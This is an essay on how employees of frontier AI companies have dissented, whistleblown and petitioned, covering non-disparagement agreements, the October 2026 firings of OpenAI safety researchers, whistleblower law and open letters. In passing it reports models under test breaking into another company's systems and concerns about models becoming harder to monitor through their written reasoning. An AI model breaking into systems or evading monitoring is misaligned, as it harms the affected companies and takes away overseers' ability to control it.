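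Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the shares he stood to lose were 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*, a list of that spring's departures. He still had a separate duty to keep OpenAI's secrets. Another researcher on the list answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, and readers tried to work out what that implied. Such guesses are nearly worthless when a ban on criticism is secret, since silence could mean that someone is content or that he is barred from speaking.

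Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may not have read them closely, but they make his account harder to accept. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless that promise had been mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

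This is one of the few cases in which dissent clearly changed a company's rule. OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to tell journalists what had happened. Publicity was the main cause of the change, because OpenAI was competing for researchers, who could now ask any employer what they would have to sign when they left.

Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team, also resigned that May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so he risked much less than a junior researcher would have. His complaint also helped Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company.

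OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, in April for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's side. After a major security incident, he sent the board a memo warning that the company had to protect its models and methods from Chinese espionage, and he says human resources reprimanded him for it. He says the leak was a planning document on safety that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Sharing safety work with outsiders was therefore already disputed at OpenAI two years before it fired three more researchers.

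### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

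Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the signers' argument that companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signers said confidentiality agreements kept employees from telling the public about risks. They also said ordinary whistleblower protection would not help, because it covers illegal acts and most of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles.

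| What the signers asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risk, and no loss of earned benefits for it | OpenAI had already released most former staff. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses against people raising safety concerns |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and California has required an internal channel at large developers since January 2026. Neither reaches an independent expert body |
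| A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Employees have signed open letters under their own names, but they disagree with OpenAI about whether it punished colleagues for openness |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes fail | No frontier company seems to have agreed to this |

OpenAI's reversal came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Anthropic's promise followed questions on an internet forum about its own severance agreements. The companies' reluctance over the fourth principle is easy to understand, because if an employee alone decides when other processes have failed, they could publish almost anything. As a compromise, the signers accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

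Some sympathetic readers found the letter frustrating. Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. A writer for *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a Northwestern University centre on AI safety, had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found a complaint about paperwork. This criticism is a little unfair to people whose contracts forbade them to give details. But Platformer had a point, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues were asking the public to trust them while giving it few facts to check.

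Senators took up the request for written rules that summer. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked OpenAI to describe its policy against retaliation and its channels for whistleblowers, and to say who received their reports.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI had opened records to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. A week later Korbak, Balesni and the third, Wang, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter and on social media, they described what OpenAI had told them.

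| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI's technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Seeking a commitment from several companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior leaders supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
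| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on formal arguments that models are safe | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Both men worked on monitorability, people's ability to spot bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. All three denied telling The Information that OpenAI's new models were harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their effort to agree on limits with other companies. They asked OpenAI to avoid making models any harder to monitor, to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to admit outside auditors.

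OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond the outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also gave NPR a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". But OpenAI did not disclose what any of the three had done, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

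At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. An employee hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so would many people who care about security. The setting removes the record that could have cleared the three researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

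The timing of the firings looks bad for OpenAI. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out that Altman had praised "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September and that OpenAI had signed the White House accord two days before news of the firings. The three, who support whistleblowers, conclude that OpenAI promised to share information and then punished people for sharing it. Their argument doesn't establish a motive, though, and a company that lets evaluators in has more reason than before to control who tells them what.

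Nobody outside OpenAI can yet choose between the accounts with much confidence. OpenAI's account is too vague to check, possibly for legal reasons. The researchers' account is specific, but they are defending their reputations and may not know everything the investigators found. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule many colleagues broke, and that OpenAI enforced it against people it found troublesome. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which supports this idea a little. Twenty House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, which is the most useful question for testing it.

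### Whom the law protects

Whether the law protects employees depends largely on whom they tell. In Nolan's article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that existing California law protects people who go to the government or law enforcement, or who report inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan concluded that the three researchers likely would not legally qualify as whistleblowers.

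Whistleblower protections are also limited by subject matter. California's general statute covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but an employee might believe that a new model could help someone make a pathogen even though the company is following its published plan and breaking no law. SB 53 was meant for this case and protects reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if nobody has acted illegally. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to state or federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. An engineer who trains models would probably not be covered. Korbak may well have been a covered employee, but the law would not protect a report to METR, which is not a state or federal authority.

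Under SB 53, once an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. If the disclosure isn't protected, the company doesn't have to prove this.

Bullock's view is defensible because officials have public duties and can keep secrets, while an employee could call almost any organisation a safety group. But officials may be unable to tell whether a technical warning is sound, which is why the signers of the 2024 letter also wanted an independent expert body. Legislators could partly address this by approving evaluators to whom employees may report. The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in that it can protect someone who goes public after official channels fail to act, or when the danger is imminent, though only for breaches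 of EU law.

New York's city council has considered paying whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies incur, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). There is some evidence that rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) examined 216 alleged corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward because the government is a customer, and 14 per cent elsewhere. However, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share.

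### Staying, leaving quietly and leaving loudly

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or complain, and that loyalty makes them complain for longer before they leave. Researchers at frontier companies have an extra reason to stay, because they can no longer see the newest models once they leave. Wang achieved a good deal from inside her company. According to her letter with Korbak and Balesni, she coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that made it popular.

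But managers can ignore an internal complaint even when employees are willing to make one. The House Democrats wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

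People who leave quietly keep their friendships, their shares and their chances of another job in a small industry. Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but when he resigned six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He soon founded a rival company. We can infer very little from his polite farewell about what he thought.

Two researchers publicly explained their resignations in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific, and he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT. In The New York Times, she argued that people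 had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them. OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. Hitzig's complaint is much easier to assess than Sharma's because outsiders can watch how the advertising develops.

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic that September. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and his resignation posts reached more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," a House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Coxon was little known and much less senior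 than Hinton or Leike, so his standing can't explain the response, which was probably due to the Hugging Face break-in. NPR reported that the break-in contributed to his decision to resign. It had also given the public a reason to listen that Sharma's readers did not have in February.

Coxon is almost certainly the "Anthropic whistleblower" whose testimony appears in a video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). He testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) names him as the former Anthropic employee among the whistleblowers due to appear. He told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction. This forecast doesn't reveal wrongdoing, so "whistleblower" is a loose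 description of him.

At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, declined to give a probability of catastrophe. She said that 1, 10 and 20 per cent would all be unacceptable, and that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. Coxon could have agreed with all of this, but he disputed that the companies behave as though they believe it, describing a culture of moving fast and fixing things later.

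Researchers who criticise their employer publicly when they leave are more convincing if they give something up to do it. Someone who only wanted attention would be unlikely to risk 85 per cent of their family's wealth, as Kokotajlo did. But leaving can also bring rewards, such as an audience, a job at a rival or an organisation of one's own. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Leaving may also become cheaper as companies go public, because former employees will be able to sell their shares without the company's help.

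### Does punishment silence other people?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may be right, but they had left a week earlier, gave no examples and had a grievance. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks employees of frontier companies whether a colleague's punishment made them hold back.

The indirect evidence suggests some fear. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter while still at the company all signed anonymously, and most of the loudest critics spoke after resigning. Fear would also be reasonable. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 per cent of the employees who had exposed their company under their own name said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Those employees often had the law on their side, so an AI researcher who reports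 a risk that breaks no law might expect no better treatment.

Punishment can also provoke people to speak out. Mitchell and thousands of others protested after Gebru lost her job, and the dismissals of October 2026 brought a demand for answers from Congress. These reactions are easy to count, but nobody sees an employee decide not to mention a smaller problem to METR. A company's employees could therefore report fewer problems even after a loud protest.

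OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the agreements had kept people quiet. If they had, criticism should have increased afterwards. Seven former employees signed the Right to Warn letter within two weeks, and Fortune reported that Kokotajlo and several others filed a court brief in 2025 opposing OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's control. This is consistent with the agreements having suppressed criticism, but the scandal over them had also given former employees a large audience and a new reason to be angry. Someone could separate these effects by counting public criticism from former OpenAI employees before and after the release, and comparing it with criticism from former employees of companies that never used such agreements.

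## What have AI company employees achieved by acting together?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 and carried on with its work, which it could hardly have done after firing several hundred. Large groups of employees at AI companies have made joint demands at least four times since 2018. They got Google to give up a military contract, brought back OpenAI's chief executive, supported Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, and asked the US government to prepare ways of controlling the speed of AI research. Their success varied a great deal, and the number of people who signed does not explain the differences.

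### Scarce skills and expert standing

Demis Hassabis told an interviewer in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes this remark at the start. It studies six years of campaigns and identifies two sources of power.

AI company employees had some bargaining power, meaning they could harm a company that refused their demands while avoiding or withstanding harm to themselves. Companies could not easily replace skilled AI staff. Estimates of how many there were worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and a specialist with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google also depended on the public using its services, so a scandal could hurt it more than it would hurt Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged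 to unions, and many had signed agreements that kept them from speaking publicly.

The other source of influence was expert standing. Officials listen to experts most readily when an issue is new and uncertain, and when the experts know the decision-makers and broadly agree with one another. Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions in 2020 but might not for long. Universities were training many more researchers, and a larger field whose members had not all attended the same small conferences might be less united.

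Belfield also cites a small survey of British technology workers. Sixteen per cent of those in AI had left an employer over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and in April 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building "warfare technology". In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. One reason it gave was that it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

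Only about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company signed the letter. Some researchers resigned, which made the threat of further departures believable. Giving in also cost Google little, since its cloud chief had reportedly told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Bad publicity, much of it caused by the letter, may have mattered as much as the letter itself.

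The Pentagon did not have to give up anything. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). This exposes a weakness in one of Belfield's models, in which employees, managers and the government can each veto military AI. A government needs only one willing supplier. Google's employees could veto their own company's part in Maven, but stopping the project would have required the staff of every capable competitor to refuse as well.

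The AI principles gave the signers less than they had wanted. Google promised not to build weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, or technology likely to cause overall harm or to violate human rights, but it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Still, a standing rule could cover future projects without a new protest each time. In August 2018 employees learned of another secret project, a censored search engine for China, and began another letter. Two of them wrote that fighting each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

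However, Google's managers had written the principles and could rewrite them without asking anyone. In February 2025, less than seven years after the employees' victory, they deleted the list of things Google would not build. Hassabis and a colleague explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, had insisted when Google bought it in 2014 that nobody use its work for defence.

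### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

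Bargaining power explains this case almost completely. OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, and they had another employer ready to hire them. Their standing as experts mattered little, because they were not giving advice about AI. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. We can't tell from the letter how many signers admired Altman, wanted to protect their shares or simply feared that the company would collapse.

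The November 2023 letter from OpenAI employees probably affected safety more than any other employee letter, though not in a way that researchers worried about safety would have chosen. OpenAI's board controlled a non-profit whose duty was to humanity and not to investors, so it was supposed to be able to stop the company if something went badly wrong. After the letter, directors had good reason to think they could not remove a popular chief executive without first convincing the staff, which might be very hard if the board's evidence of a danger was secret.

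### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Either company could therefore undercut Anthropic's refusal, as Amazon and Microsoft had undercut Google's.

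Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to prevent this with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI at first. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's models. The open letter soon had over 450 signatures, about half anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March it had nearly 900.

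The companies did not act together. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on a contract with the same limits that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI reached its own agreement hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, and it seemed to Nolan that OpenAI had accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label previously applied only to foreign companies.

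The letter may have influenced what OpenAI asked for, since Altman was answering his employees when he promised them limits. But he also had to answer the public, and OpenAI kept the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned and said that the limits "deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan reported no other departures. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent of researchers had said they would at least threaten to resign over lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI's staff, because they could believe Altman's assurance that the contract ruled out such weapons.

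Anthropic sued the government in March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Because they relied on their standing as experts and made no threats, that standing mattered more than their small number.

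### The July 2026 statement

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck.

The signers warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

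They did not list the tools, but some supporters gave examples. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who would start by making companies disclose more about how they train their most powerful models and use them internally. Countries would then need ways to check one another's promises. Mowshowitz also points to a finding that an outsider can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the company reports enough detail. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a company's computing and check whether it matched what the company claimed.

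A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The last column below gives rough shares of each company's staff.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
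| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

Senior signers from Anthropic included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Sutskever also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, was conspicuously missing. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had signed by the end of the first day.

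The staff shares come from Andrew Trask, who divided slightly later counts of signatures (546, 350 and 199) by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Those employee numbers leave out people without a profile and include some who have left the company. The Google figure is the least reliable because Trask's total of 10,219 employees seems to cover little more than Google DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The 199 signers would be roughly 0.1% of Google's whole workforce.

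Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more solid. OpenAI's share would match Anthropic's only if LinkedIn's count of OpenAI employees were almost three times too high. At every company, researchers probably signed at a higher rate than staff overall. If, for illustration, a third of OpenAI's staff did technical work and all its signers came from that third, 10 per cent of the technical staff would have signed. However, the list also includes a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive, who know their companies well but have no special expertise in whether AI research can run out of control.

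### Was the statement too soft?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, went through the text clause by clause. He was glad it existed but thought it far too mild. The signers began by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers starting a warning that a bridge might collapse by describing how much it could improve people's commutes. He also disliked the request for time to "address emerging risks", because a legislator might take this to mean break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers meant the end of humanity. He doubted that security measures and oversight could contain machines that were improving themselves.

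Mowshowitz, who reproduces these comments, agreed that the signers should have asked for the option to stop, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. The signers' remarks support him. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed while writing that he or she was "not in favor of stopping", and probably would not have signed Soares's wording. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and would not have signed a promise never to stop.

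The compromise helped show that many insiders were worried, but it made it harder for legislators to know what those insiders would support. For example, a member of Congress who proposed limiting the computing power used for automated research could not assume that even half the signers agreed.

### Was it a cover for collusion or capture?

On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when rival chief executives publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on pacing, but that it began to take shape with the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

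The plaintiffs' own position weakens their use of the statement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The July text contains only a request to the government, and American antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. That protection would not cover a private agreement, and John Schulman had written in his comment as a signer that he would like companies to start designing coordination voluntarily. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he announced that he had signed.

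Regulatory capture is a different worry, because companies can seek it legally. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that a system for pacing could make a few companies indispensable, because they would define the dangers and help write the rules. Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the companies' coordination in September, citing liability and competition. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, replied to such suspicions by calling the industry's new caution responsible and not self-interested, though an executive's word is weak evidence on this question.

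A better reply is that rules on automating frontier research would at first apply almost entirely to the signers' own employers, since hardly anyone else can automate it. Scott's worry would become more serious if those companies also set the tests newcomers had to pass before catching up. Legislators could reduce that risk by having people who don't work for the companies set the tests, but the signers left open who should do it.

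### Why not just stop?

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This criticism applies most strongly to Amodei and other executives, who help decide how fast their companies develop AI.

The signers answer that the companies face a collective action problem, which Anthropic also cited in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company gains customers and influence by going faster, whatever its rivals do, so without an enforceable agreement they all race, even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

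This explains well why one company would achieve little by stopping completely, but it is a weaker excuse for doing nothing. A company can take smaller steps alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run by six weeks in November. Employees can also refuse particular work without quitting, though no signer promised to do so if the government ignored the request.

The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem between countries, asking why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, and Mowshowitz's post suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. China might still refuse such an agreement or break it, which is why the signers wanted verification tools before anyone negotiated a slowdown.

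### The open-weights letter

Four days before the employees' statement, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers feared that the US government would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't see. They warned that if a few companies controlled all the best models, a mistake at one could affect everyone, and said that open models let independent researchers look for flaws and build safeguards. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

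Organisations signed this letter, whereas individuals signed the other, so this one is much better evidence of commercial interests than of anyone's beliefs. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, for example, gains from every extra model that needs its chips. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, did not sign. Amodei replied that a developer can't withdraw or update a model's weights after releasing them, though he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

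Meta was divided. The company signed the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed the employees' statement on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". OpenAI supported both texts. Someone could sincerely support both, wanting today's models to be free to download but also wanting a way to slow the automation of research. But the two aims conflict once an open model is good enough to do AI research by itself. Even if a government then limited what a handful of companies do with their own models, anyone with enough computing power could continue the research with the downloaded one.

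### When do employees win?

| Case | Demand | Signers | Who could grant it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google leaves the project and never builds warfare technology | 3,000, about 3.5% of staff | Google's managers | Google left and adopted weaker principles, which it revised in 2025 |
| Altman's return, 2023 | The board reinstates Altman and resigns | Over 700, more than 90% of staff | OpenAI's board | Altman returned and most of the board left |
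| Military limits, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse the Pentagon's terms together | Nearly 900 | The managers of both companies | OpenAI made its own agreement |
| Pacing, July 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for pacing | 1,134 at launch | The US government, with other countries | Two companies and some members of Congress endorsed it |

Employees have done best when a single employer could give them what they wanted and needed them more than it needed what they opposed. The employees who won at Google in 2018 were a tiny minority of staff, and those who won at OpenAI in 2023 were almost the entire staff. Both groups asked their own company for something it could do at once. In February 2026, employees needed two rival companies to refuse a powerful customer, and each company could gain by giving in first. The signers of the July statement had to rely on their standing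 as experts because the US government does not depend on AI researchers as their employers do.

That gave them some influence. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement a week later, in Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. He mentioned the serious warnings from people who build AI, but he called for mandatory rules, which the signers had not requested, and based his case on the recent break-ins by AI models. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for safety teams and auditors. These are useful for pacing, but they are not an international effort to develop pacing tools.

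Two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such a letter can work. One argued that employees' letters succeed when they pressure managers, as in 2023, and that this one would fail as the physicists' appeals against nuclear weapons did. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, and that a public signal from credible people makes it easier for them to justify acting. Both could be right, since this helps only officials who already want to act.

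Support from executives probably helps employees influence governments. Altman could tell White House officials directly that the world might need to slow AI development, and reporters paid attention to the July statement because chief scientists had signed it. Executive support also makes signing safer. In February, when employers had not agreed to the signers' demand, about half the early signers were anonymous, compared with 24 per cent at the July launch. July's milder request may explain some of that difference.

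But executive support makes a letter less likely to change the company. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement. A company is unlikely to help write a demand that would seriously burden it, and the final text contains no demands on the companies. Executive support also makes it harder to tell what employees think. Anthropic's staff could sign a petition that their chief executive had signed. Doing so is no evidence of courage and only weak evidence of conviction, because some people may have signed to please their managers. Google employees' signatures in 2018 were stronger evidence of both, because their managers wanted the contract.

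Employees may also have less time to use their bargaining power than Belfield expected. He worried that universities would train too many competitors for their jobs. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, and Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose their bargaining power over time. If companies automate AI research, they will need fewer of the employees who can now threaten to leave. That prospect gives the signers of the July statement a personal reason to want a slower pace, which their critics have mostly overlooked. It also gives them a reason to ask their employers for binding commitments while a mass resignation would still hurt the companies.
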